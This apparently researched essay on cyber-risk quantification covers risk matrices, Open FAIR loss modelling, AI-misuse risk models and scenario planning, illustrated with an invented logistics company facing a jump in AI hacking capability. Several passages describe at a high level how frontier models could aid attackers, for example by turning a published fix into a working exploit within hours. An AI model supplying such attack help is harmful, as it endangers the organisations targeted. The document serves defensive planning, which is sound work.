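Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, whose paper JPT summarises, searched a library of oil and gas papers and found 30 that recommended risk matrices as best practice and showed one in use. A higher score meant a worse risk in 25 of these papers, but in the other five a score of 1 was the worst.

Whether a register scores the worst band as 5 or as 1 can change the ranking of risks, even when the judgments behind the scores stay the same. Suppose a jump is in the lowest of five likelihood bands and the highest impact band, while a middling risk is in band three on both. If 5 is worst, the jump scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the middling risk scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the middling risk ranks first. If 1 is worst, the jump scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the middling risk still scores 9, but lower scores are now more serious, so the jump ranks first.

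Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also widened and narrowed the bands and found that the ranking changed with them, except where impact scores rose with the size of the loss. The most common design scores impact this way, but its rankings can still change. If the logistics company redraws its impact scale so that band three covers $10–50 million and band four covers $50–250 million, the strike drops to band three, the intrusion stays in band four, and the two now tie at 12. The three found no rule for choosing boundaries, and no published study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. *The risk of using risk matrices*, a thesis from the same project, concludes that these flaws are inherent in risk matrices.

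### How people read the words and the grid

Many companies label their bands with words alone. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites work by the psychologist David Budescu with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por. They asked people to read sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and put a number on terms such as "unlikely". The answers varied widely, even among readers who had the panel's guide to what each term meant. The researchers recommended printing the numbers next to the words.

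Likelihood labels on company scales can also be too broad. In one of Talbot's examples, "unlikely" can mean anything up to 35%, which would cover the odds of an intrusion at the logistics company both before and after the jump. Sutherland and colleagues mention that intelligence analysts have used "serious possibility" for odds from 20 to 80%.

Wall reports that people treat probabilities from zero to about 5% as if they were zero, and give too much weight to those between 5% and 40%. The logistics company's two figures, 4% and 5.2%, fall on either side of 5%, which is also a boundary in the National Risk Register. A director may ignore a 4% risk and worry about a 5.2% risk, even though the difference is one extra intrusion in about 83 years.

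The best evidence on whether people understand the grid itself comes from two online experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, with a total of 2,699 adults chosen to match the UK population by age and sex. Each person saw invented flood risks in only one format. The main test was 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two risks had its likelihood cut more.

The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared plain text with three grids. Average scores were 7.2 for the text, 7.2 for a grid with square cells, 7.6 for one with rectangular cells, and 7.75 for one whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner. Only the last did reliably better than the text, and the difference was small.

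The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the axes. Some people saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw geometric labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show that each band is five times the one before. The geometric labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer directly from the new labels. The gain was still large without those questions.

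In a board paper, how the likelihood is labelled seems to matter more than whether there is a grid. In the second experiment, both kinds of grid beat text once the team included simpler questions about reading a risk's position, averaging 14.0 and 14.3 out of 24 against 12.9 for text. On the comparison questions alone, no format was reliably better than another in head-to-head tests. Text with geometric labels and a separate key scored 10.9 out of 18, nearly the same as the best grid at 11.05.

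Better labels would not solve the logistics company's problem, however. Its row would go from 25 to 125 once the team allowed for a jump, and a director who read the labels correctly would conclude that the risk had grown fivefold, when it had grown by 30%.

Colour can mislead as well. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group behind the experiments, reports further studies in which people favoured spending that moved a risk from one colour to another. The most numerate people were the most prone to this. A board with that habit might pay to cut a risk from 5.2% to 4.9% because the cell changes colour, and pass over a plan that would halve the risk of intrusions after a capability jump, from 16% to 8%, because the colour stays the same. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

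### What defenders reply

Talbot answers the critics point by point, and accepts most of Cox's conclusions within the scope of Cox's paper. His main complaint is that critics test bad grids in isolation. He says few organisations use a two-by-two matrix, and a competent user would have a written threat assessment and clear definitions of each band before rating anything. Under ISO's process, companies decide how to spend money after they rate risks, so the grid is not meant to allocate resources. Talbot also thinks that multiplying likelihood by impact sets the matrix up to fail, and would use the scores only to put risks in a rough order.

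This is a fair reply to several of the criticisms. If a board only wants to know which ten risks to discuss, it hardly matters whether the intrusion row is third or fourth. Cox advised using matrices "with caution" and explaining the judgements built into them, and Talbot quotes this advice with approval. Some critics also have an alternative to offer, such as Krisper, whose research group is developing a quantitative tool, but Talbot sells software that builds matrices.

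The reply works less well for a capability jump. Talbot says scores bunch in the middle of the grid because companies have already dealt with their worst risks and do not bother to list trivial ones. The few risks that remain at the edge are rare and severe events, such as earthquakes and terrorism, which Talbot says need a different kind of management. A capability jump belongs in this group. The defence that a good user brings other information to the grid assumes that directors receive that information too, but they usually see only the summary.

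A partial remedy is to keep the grid and print three figures next to the row: the chance of a jump, the expected intrusions without one, and the expected intrusions with one. This would at least distinguish the two logistics companies, and it would let the board set the colours itself. Wall points out that likelihood and impact do not describe a risk until somebody adds how much the decision-maker minds each outcome, and that colours chosen by anyone else are meaningless. For a company, how much it minds each outcome is its risk appetite.

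None of these experiments specifically recruited company directors. Sutherland and colleagues interviewed professional risk managers when designing their questions, but the participants were members of the public. Each grid showed only one or two risks, while a board's may show thirty. In the second experiment, the 359 participants who had used a risk matrix before did comparatively well with the ordinary design, perhaps because it was familiar, and the team says this group needs further study. Directors have seen many grids, so they may gain less from new labels than the public did.

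The Cambridge team's participants worked alone, so the study also did not measure discussion, the benefit that defenders value most. A better test for boards would show one group of directors the two logistics companies as coloured rows and another group the underlying frequencies, then compare how long each group discussed the jump and what it chose to fund.

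## Modelling the loss as a range of outcomes

Loss modelling gives the board a range of possible annual losses, with a probability attached to each, instead of a coloured cell. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen recommend replacing each score with an estimate of the chance of the event within a year and a range that the estimator is 90% sure contains the cost. They also recommend training estimators on questions with known answers until their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. The invented logistics company has in effect made both estimates. Its range for the cost of a serious intrusion is $4.5 million to $200 million, with a median of $30 million.

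Open FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a more detailed method, breaks the frequency and the cost into smaller parts. The Open Group, a consortium of more than 800 organisations, defines the terms in its *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* standard.

### How often an attack would succeed

The Open Group defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The loss event frequency is the expected number of damaging incidents per year. It equals the threat event frequency, which is how often somebody attacks, whether or not the attack works, multiplied by vulnerability, which is the chance that an attack causes a loss.

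The logistics company expects 0.4 serious attempts a year, or two every five years, and its security team thinks 10% of them would succeed. That gives the 0.04 intrusions a year used in the earlier examples.

A company with good records can calculate its vulnerability by dividing the number of successful attacks by the total number of attacks. Otherwise the analyst compares threat capability, the force that attackers can apply, with resistance strength, the force that the controls can withstand. The standard expresses both as percentiles of the attacker population. If the company's controls would stop 90% of potential attackers, and all of them are equally likely to attack, its vulnerability is 10%.

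A sudden improvement in AI is hard to capture in percentiles. If better AI helped every attacker equally, their ranking would stay the same, and the median attacker would still be at the 50th percentile. The company's resistance strength would fall, perhaps from the 90th percentile to the 80th, even though its controls hadn't changed. An analyst who reuses last year's resistance strength would therefore miss the jump.

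A jump in AI capability can also raise the number of attempted attacks. The Open Group lists the value of the target, the effort required and the risk of getting caught as factors in whether an attacker acts. AISI's attempt at a simulated network, which cost $46, suggests that AI reduces the effort.

The company's security team assumes that a jump would double the number of attempts, to 0.8 a year, and their success rate, to 20%. Intrusions would then rise to 0.16 a year, four times as many as before.

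People who study these models disagree about how much each input would change. A commentator in Insurance Day argues that frontier models most plausibly increase attackers' capability and may only marginally affect their intent. The insurance modelling firm CyberCube, in *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), expects AI to give advanced abilities to many people who lacked them, including some who don't regard themselves as attackers. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?*, expect attacks to increase in speed, scale and complexity. They also expect defence to get stronger, but think the costs may favour attackers. If the number of attempts stayed at 0.4 and only the success rate doubled, the logistics company would face 0.08 intrusions a year, half of what its team assumes.

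### From frequency to a curve of losses

Under Open FAIR, analysts estimate the cost of an incident by adding up six forms of loss: lost productivity, incident response, asset replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. For the logistics company, these might include idle depots, outside specialists, rebuilt servers and lawsuits from customers whose deliveries never arrived. Some losses come later, when customers or regulators react. The standard describes the usual result as a distribution with a "fat tail", in which most losses are small but a few are enormous.

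Frequency and cost are both uncertain, so analysts combine them with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates thousands of possible years at random and counts what happens in them. For the logistics company, one simulated year would work like this:

1. Draw whether an AI capability jump happens, with a 10% chance.
2. Draw the number of intrusions, using an average of 0.16 if there was a jump and 0.04 if there was not.
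3. Draw a cost for each intrusion from the company's lognormal curve.
4. Add up the costs to get the year's loss.

In 100,000 simulated years, about 95,000 would have no serious intrusion, and nearly 800 would have losses above $100 million. A loss exceedance curve plots the share of years in which the loss exceeds each amount. The next table shows points on three of these curves. Simple multiplication gives almost the same answers as simulation here, because two intrusions in one year are rare.

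| | As things stand | Allowing for a possible jump | After a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year × chance of success | 0.4 × 10% | blend of the other two | 0.8 × 20% |
| Intrusions a year | 0.04 | 0.052 | 0.16 |
| Expected annual loss | $2.3 million | $3.0 million | $9.3 million |
| Chance of a loss above $30 million | 2.0% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
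| Chance of a loss above $200 million | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The expected annual loss is the intrusion frequency multiplied by the $58 million average cost. It is useful for comparing risks and setting budgets, but the company will almost never lose $3 million in a year. It will usually lose nothing and occasionally lose tens of millions.

Hubbard and Seiersen suggest that the board draw its own curve, showing how much risk it would tolerate at each size of loss. Suppose the logistics company's directors would accept no more than a 1% yearly chance of losing over $100 million. The company is within that limit today, even after allowing for a possible jump, but an actual jump would put it well outside.

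The blended curve does not show this. If its intrusions cost the same, the second invented company would have an identical blended curve, but its chance of losing over $100 million after a jump would be only about 1.0%. Directors should therefore see a separate curve for the world after a jump. Jump years make up one in ten simulated years but produce about three in ten losses above $100 million.

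The curves also help in comparing defences. *Updates to the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (The Open Group, 2020) distinguishes loss prevention controls, which reduce how often losses occur, from loss mitigation controls, which reduce their size. After a jump, a prevention measure that halved the number of intrusions at the logistics company would cut its expected annual loss from $9.3 million to about $4.7 million. A mitigation measure that halved the cost of each intrusion, such as faster recovery from backups, would do the same. But the prevention measure would leave the chance of losing more than $100 million at 1.2%, above the board's limit, while the mitigation measure would lower it to 0.8%. On a risk matrix, each measure might move the row by one band, making them look equally good.

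### Models of AI's contribution to cyber losses

The logistics company's security team guessed that attempts and success rates would both double. Since 2025 researchers have tried to estimate such increases more systematically. Earlier cybersecurity benchmarks measured AI models' hacking skills, but *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that none connected particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself.

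*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), by the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators, is the most detailed attempt. It presents nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by leading state hackers. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The product of the first two is a version of Open FAIR's threat event frequency, counted across all victims instead of one company.

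The team first estimated each factor assuming attackers get no useful help from AI, mostly using data a few years old. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. One level of ability matched the best AI systems of late 2025, which completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. At the "saturated" level, the system could complete the hardest tasks the team used from each benchmark.

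Nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into real attacks, so the team relied on expert judgement. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this process takes about eight weeks and costs about $10,000 for one scenario. For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

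In seven of the nine models, AI at the late-2025 level increased the expected damage, and AI at the saturated level increased it more. No single factor explained the increase across all the models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. This gives some support to the logistics company's decision to raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, but it doesn't show that doubling is the right amount.

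Expected damage fell in the two other models, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's estimates, which assumed that AI tools would hinder attackers and often had narrower ranges than the original data. The ransomware result therefore gives directors of large companies little reason for reassurance.

The team could compare Claude with human experts on the small-company model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The experts also disagreed among themselves more about quantities than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. The range of possible losses is therefore widest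 for the abilities that a future jump would bring.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They assumed that defences stay the same while attackers improve, and SaferAI had not yet checked the models against real incidents. The results also measure worldwide damage, so a company cannot enter them directly in its register. The company can borrow the models' structure and ask its own security staff to estimate the change in each factor.

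A commenter on SaferAI's article criticised the structure itself, arguing that experts would do better if asked directly about annual damage, especially when they know more about an AI model than its benchmark scores. The commenter thought Mythos Preview's scores were a poor guide to its likely impact. Multiplying separate factors also leaves out feedback. Attacks may become more frequent if they are very profitable, and companies may spend more on defence if they start losing too much.

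SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single estimate of total damage does not show which part of an attack to defend against. It agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and plans to add evidence from simulated networks and real incidents. It also accepted that the models' static defences were a serious drawback. The exchange did not settle which method is more accurate, and SaferAI has not yet tested them against each other. A board can ask for both a direct estimate of the loss after a jump and one built up from attempts, success rates and costs. If the two differ greatly, at least one is missing something.

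### Estimates without much data

The most common objection to loss modelling is that people make up the inputs. Analysts with little data often ask an expert for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, then fit a smooth curve, called a PERT distribution, to the three numbers. The curve's average is the minimum plus four times the most likely value plus the maximum, all divided by six. The actuarial firm Milliman objects in *Know your cyber blind spots* (2021) that modellers then run simulations as if these rough estimates were historical records.

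Suppose the logistics company's team thinks that a jump would lead to between 0.4 and 1.6 attempts a year, most likely 0.7, and a success rate of between 10% and 38%, most likely 18%. The averages are the 0.8 and 20% used in the table. Together, the lowest values imply no increase in intrusions and an expected annual loss of $2.3 million, while the highest imply a fifteenfold increase and a loss of about $35 million. A board that sees only the $9.3 million average will overestimate how certain the team is.

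The Open Group accepts part of this criticism. It warns against tools that give results more precise than their inputs can support, and says risk analyses should not be considered predictions. Advocates can also reply that a risk matrix relies on the same guesses, and that a loss model at least lets a director challenge the 20% success rate, see how much the answer changes, and ask what evidence would settle the question.

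Companies can also revise their guesses. *Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's judgement and adjust it as data arrive. In a simple version, the logistics company's team treats its estimate of 0.16 intrusions a year as if it had seen one intrusion in 6.25 years. If two years pass after the jump without an intrusion, the estimate falls to 1 ÷ 8.25, or about 0.12. If 50 similar companies instead suffer five intrusions between them in one year, it falls to 6 ÷ 56.25, or about 0.11. Data from other companies reduce the uncertainty much faster than waiting for the company's own data would.

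A company's own experience is a poor test of its model. Even at 0.16 intrusions a year, a company would have a 53% chance of going four years without one. Kovrr, which sells these models, concedes in *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026) that a company could lose less than expected for ten years and then exceed its one-in-a-hundred loss twice in eighteen months.

Simple comparisons between companies can mislead too. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of empirical research on cyber harm, shows that companies that spend more on security, or apply more updates, can seem to get hacked more when they may simply be bigger targets. Once researchers account for each company's threat level and exposure, security measures matter a good deal, especially when a study measures security in several ways. The review also warns that looking only at losses encourages fatalism. For the logistics company,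 this is a reason to put more effort into estimating attackers' success rate, which it can reduce, than into refining its estimate of a disaster's cost.

### Data from before a jump

Even good loss data describe the past, so a jump in AI capability makes some of them out of date. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), one of the largest published sources, draws on more than 150,000 publicly reported incidents. It estimates that a typical company's yearly chance of a significant incident rose from 2.5% to 9.3% between 2008 and 2024. The median loss rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million, and the cost of more extreme events rose fivefold to $32 million.

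The study would have been a poor guide to April 2026. In the invented example, a jump quadruples the company's intrusions in one year, while Cyentia's typical probability took 16 years to rise by about as much. Jack Freund, a fellow at the institute, warns that a company that does not recalibrate is planning for conditions that no longer exist.

The long-run trend is also less certain than it appears from those numbers. Cyentia found that the chance of an incident fell at the very largest companies while it rose at smaller ones. Woods and Böhme found that researchers disagreed about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent. The counts depend on what companies disclose, and disclosure laws have changed.

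Past data are still useful for estimating quantities that a jump would change less. The cost of rebuilding servers or notifying customers, for example, probably depends little on whether the attacker used AI. A company can therefore take its starting frequency and costs from past data and apply a separate, explicit increase for a jump. If the increase proves wrong, the company can replace it without rebuilding the rest of the model.

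Cyber insurers have been through a similar shift. In 2019 claims rose sharply after a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep became public and criminals quickly took up rented ransomware. CyberCube reports that the US industry's average loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, rose by 30 percentage points. Insurers as a group recognised the full effect only when they saw their annual results in early 2020, and then raised prices. A company that updates its loss model once a year could face a similar delay.

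After the Mythos announcement, CyberCube published estimates from its existing models. They gave a 25% chance that an insurer's loss ratio would exceed its plan by 10 points in a year, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a low single-digit chance of 30 points. These figures cover bad years from any cause, so they are not forecasts of an AI jump. The models treat a rise as large as the one in 2019 as very unlikely, though it happened only seven years earlier. CyberCube called Mythos a good reason to review its assumptions.

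CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less inhibited, and the firm thought both might now be true. This mode is close to having a separate loss curve for the world after a jump in AI capability, which a company can build in a spreadsheet. The modelling of AI itself was still at an early stage, and *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* (CyberCube, 2026) called on catastrophe modellers to begin including AI.

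### Very large losses and shared failures

A few very large incidents account for much of the total cost of cyber attacks. Lopez and colleagues cite a survey of the French insurance market in which insurers' loss ratio was 167%, but would have been 85% without four of the 182 claims. Those four claims therefore made up about half of what the insurers paid out.

Losses like these can have a heavier tail than the lognormal curve that the logistics company uses. Lopez and colleagues describe a Pareto tail, in which the chance of a loss exceeding a large amount *y* falls in proportion to *y* raised to the power −1/γ. The chance falls more slowly when γ is larger. If γ is above 0.5, the variance of the losses is infinite. If it is above 1, the average is also infinite, and an insurer cannot calculate a fair premium.

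Suppose the logistics company keeps its median of $30 million and its 95th percentile of $200 million, but uses a Pareto tail with γ = 0.8 above $200 million. The average cost of an intrusion rises from $58 million to about $90 million, and the expected annual loss after a jump rises from $9.3 million to about $14 million. With γ = 0.9, the average cost would be about $140 million. The company can't determine from its data which of these curves is right, because hardly any company has suffered several losses above $200 million.

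The chance of a loss above $100 million is the same under all three curves because they differ only above $200 million. A board should therefore rely more on that chance than on the expected loss, and ask separately whether the company could survive a loss several times larger. Murray and colleagues suspect that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount, and admit that their method handles extreme losses poorly.

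Woods and Böhme found that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional compared with other kinds of harm. That weakens the claim that cyber risk is uniquely impossible to model, though it does not make the largest losses any easier to estimate. The logistics company's curve is already pessimistic by published standards. Cyentia Institute found a median of $47 million among the 100 largest losses in a decade of data, while the company expects half of its serious intrusions to cost more than $30 million. A real company using such figures would have to explain why it expects such large losses.

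The other difficulty is that a jump could affect many companies at once. The WannaCry ransomware hit around 300,000 computers in 150 countries within a week in May 2017. Lopez and colleagues put the loss at about $2 billion and say WannaCry's contagiousness was low compared with what a true cyber catastrophe might bring. Insurance Business' *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* reports that analysts warned in 2026 that a single widespread flaw, found and exploited with AI, could affect thousands of organisations at once. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, the median cost of extreme incidents involving several organisations was $90 million.

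This is mainly a problem for insurers, who rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. But it also affects a single company's register, because its suppliers would be under attack too. Suppose the logistics company's main software supplier also faces 0.04 serious intrusions a year now and 0.16 after a jump. If the risk manager models the two rows separately, using the blended 0.052 for each, the chance of both happening in a year is about 0.27%. If both rows depend on the same jump, the chance is 0.40%, about 1.5 times as high. The risk manager can fix this by drawing the jump once in each simulated year and using that result for every row it affects. Analysts who follow Open FAIR's assumption that its factors are independent could easily leave out this step.

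The cost of each intrusion might also rise, since recovery specialists would be in short supply. The logistics company's curves all omit this, so they probably understate the losses in a year when many companies need help.

### How many companies quantify

Few companies have a model of this kind to update. In the insurance broker Aon's 2025 survey of global risks, only 13% of respondents had quantified their exposure to cyber risk, though they ranked it as their top risk. The survey covered nearly 3,000 risk managers and executives in 63 countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Top Business Risks* (2025). By comparison, 89% had a plan to respond to an attack, according to Aon's *Cyber Risk* (2025).

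Aon sells quantification services and the insurance that companies may buy after using them, so it benefits if low uptake worries directors. The figure is also hard to interpret because some companies might count a single worst-case estimate as "quantified" and others only a full simulation.

Older figures don't suggest rapid growth. In a 2021 survey by PwC, which also sells this service, 17% of cyber managers said they had quantified their cyber risks and another 60% said they were starting to. PwC's respondents worked in security, so they may have known of models that Aon's respondents had not seen.

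Models that allow for AI are probably rarer still. The lawyer Emma Wright, in Board Agenda, cites an Aon poll of 75 organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Only 18.5% had assessed their risks with AI included, and more than a quarter had not quantified their risks recently. Most boards probably had no loss model to update when the jump became public in April 2026.

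## Planning for the jump without giving it a probability

The logistics company's loss model relies on a 10% chance of a jump, a figure its security team could not really defend. Some planners would leave the figure out and ask only what the company would do after a jump.

### The case against a number

Their main complaint is that a number hides how little anyone knows. A director who reads "10%" in a board paper cannot tell whether it comes from decades of records or a ten-minute conversation, and the figure looks as solid as the fire estimate next to it. The board may then spend its meeting arguing over whether 10% should be 5%, though neither figure would help anyone when the depots' computers stop working.

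In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) object on principle to assigning probabilities in a "large world", where people cannot list everything that might happen. A die roll belongs to a "small world", where all the outcomes are known and anyone can give the odds. Nobody can list all the ways AI might develop or all the uses criminals might find for it, so on this view any percentage is illegitimate. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the short term is easier because fewer things can happen in it, so the objection is weaker for a one-year risk rating than for a ten-year strategy.

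Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* proposes replacing probability with the economist G. L. S. Shackle's measure of how surprised a person would be by an outcome. Several outcomes can be equally unsurprising, so planners don't have to divide 100% among them.

The objection goes too far if it means nobody can usefully give odds on open-ended events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, with questions such as whether the Syrian government would fall. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning team's errors were 25% to 70% lower than its rivals', which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. But the organisers chose questions about events they thought were between 10% and 90% likely, and Tetlock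 and colleagues expect such methods to help less as events get rarer. The logistics company's 10% is at the edge of that range, so the tournaments offer it only weak support.

### From Shell's scenarios to bank supervision

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell began trying out scenarios around 1970. The economist Pierre Wack ran the work from 1971 to 1981 and later described it in *Scenarios* (1985). Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so forecasts fail when a large change is coming, which is when a company needs them most.

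Shell's French company tested the method with two uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep or loosen the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Combining them gave four scenarios, which led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. The planners then wrote four more for Shell's top managers: a continuation of existing trends, a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing governments took, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. The managers accepted the numbers but could not see what action to take in response.

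The planners' next attempt began with what each oil-producing government wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, so Iran would eventually prefer higher prices to higher production. Managers could reason about such motives much as they already reasoned about the geology of a drilling site.

Wack also separated real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, a planner knows that Rishikesh will see the effects within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. For a board in late 2026, the spread of Mythos-class hacking ability to other AI developers is probably a predetermined element, but how criminals will use that ability is a real uncertainty.

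According to Wack, the method prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). But Wack was reporting on his own work, and one company's success cannot show that the scenarios caused it. According to the management magazine strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them, as Shell did at first.

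Financial supervisors have partly solved this problem by defining what counts as passing a scenario. Since March 2022, UK regulators have required banks, insurers and some other financial firms to list their important services and set an impact tolerance for each one, which is the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm to customers or markets. Firms usually express the tolerance as a length of time, and they must be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. They set it on the assumption that the disruption will happen, so they cannot meet it by arguing that the disruption is unlikely.

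UK supervisors also require many financial firms to run reverse stress tests. These start with the firm's failure and work back to what could cause it, whereas ordinary stress tests start with an event and estimate the damage it would do. A reverse stress test can therefore reveal dangers that nobody thought to put in a scenario.

These rules still rely partly on likelihood. The word "plausible" excludes a meteor strike on the data centre, so somebody has decided that some events are too improbable to plan for, without writing down where the line is.

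### The European Systemic Risk Board's three scenarios

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, published in July 2026 after the April jump, presents three AI hacking scenarios in order of severity.

In the mildest scenario, criminal gangs get hold of frontier models and attack smaller banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. Most banks suffer minor losses, but one goes through resolution, the official process for winding down or rescuing a failing bank. Several cryptocurrency companies go bankrupt. Customers move their money from small banks to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs.

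In the middle scenario, the models stay in the hands of a few powerful states. Their intelligence services spend three months gaining hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice odd behaviour in their systems and mostly put it down to noise. Payments continue as normal, but foreign competitors learn the banks' plans and gradually take their business.

In the worst scenario, a hostile state gets a working copy of a model. It breaks into the systems that process payments and settle trades across the EU, while Western intelligence expects it to attack defence, energy and water companies. When it can no longer hide what it has, it disrupts the systems all at once, spreads false information to cause panic, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in.

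The ESRB offers these scenarios as illustrations "without any implied likelihood", and says that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Elsewhere in the report, it says that frontier models make disruption to critical functions significantly more likely, mainly because defenders have lost time. A company that finds a flaw usually gives the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before publishing, and attackers used to need further time to write a working attack. Current models can study a newly released fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and produce an attack in much less than a day. But the ESRB doesn't say which scenarios are more likely than others, so its report doesn't help a bank that can prepare for only one of them decide which to choose.

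All three scenarios also assume that EU defenders lack comparable models, which was largely true during the US export controls in June. Defenders' access has widened since then, so a board that uses the scenarios should add a version in which it has the tools but too few staff to install the fixes.

The worst scenario resembles the danger that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), raised in a letter to the G20 on 28 August. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports his warning that frontier AI may change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms rely on a few suppliers. Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption at several suppliers at once and warned of trouble if their processes for changing, testing and recovering systems could not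 adapt. The FSB's summary (2026) adds that authorities should support the safe release of new models.

The call to prepare for simultaneous disruption applies well beyond banking. A typical continuity plan assumes that other companies are still operating, so that specialists are available, a competitor can take on the overflow, and the software supplier can provide support.

### Three cases for the logistics company

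The hypothetical logistics company can build its own scenarios in a few days. Its planners start by separating what is settled from what is uncertain. The company runs old warehouse software, all its depots depend on one central dispatch system, and criminals will probably have models like Mythos Preview before long. The two uncertainties that would matter a lot are whether fixes reach the company before attackers do, and whether an attack hits only the company or its suppliers and rivals too.

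These two drivers could give four combinations, but three cases are enough. In "too many fixes", the company installs everything in time but has to rush, and a faulty update stops dispatch for a day. Many companies were already dealing with something close to this by mid-2026. Wack thought a set of scenarios must include one that managers would recognise as their own view, because they tend to reject a set that contains only strange ones. Faulty updates can also be expensive. The ESRB cites the July 2024 failure, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than an estimated $5 billion.

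In the "hit alone" scenario, criminals get in through the old warehouse software and wipe the servers at all twelve depots. In the "hit together" scenario, a flaw in widely used software lets criminals do the same to the company, its main software supplier and several rival carriers in one week.

The planners then need some facts about the business, which are invented here. The company moves 20,000 pallets a day and earns $5 million a day from them. Without computers, staff working on paper can send out only 5,000 a day. The other 15,000 pile up, and the depots have spare floor space for 45,000, so they are full after three days. From then on, the company can accept only 5,000 pallets a day.

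The company's money would last longer, 25 days on paper. It would earn $1.25 million a day while spending $4.75 million on its usual costs and $0.5 million on recovery, so its $100 million in cash and available credit would shrink by $4 million a day.

Recovery would start with rebuilding the central dispatch system on empty machines, which takes four days. A technical crew would then need two days for each depot. The planners assume that normal trade resumes only when all twelve depots are back, because goods move between them overnight. Recovery would take 28 days in total with the company's one crew, or 12 days with two more crews from a recovery firm.

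| | Too many fixes | Hit alone | Hit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside help | Not needed | Two hired crews | None available |
| Days until normal trade | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Money lost by then | $4 million | $48 million | $112 million |
| Does the company survive? | Yes | Yes | No, cash runs out on day 25 |
| Decisions it changes | Replace old warehouse software; test updates on one depot first | Sign a contract with a recovery firm; keep backups offline | Train a second crew; arrange more credit |

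The contract with a recovery firm shows why the cases need to contrast. It saves the company in "hit alone" but does nothing in "hit together", when all the recovery firm's other customers are calling too. A board that had studied only "hit alone" would probably have felt safe after signing.

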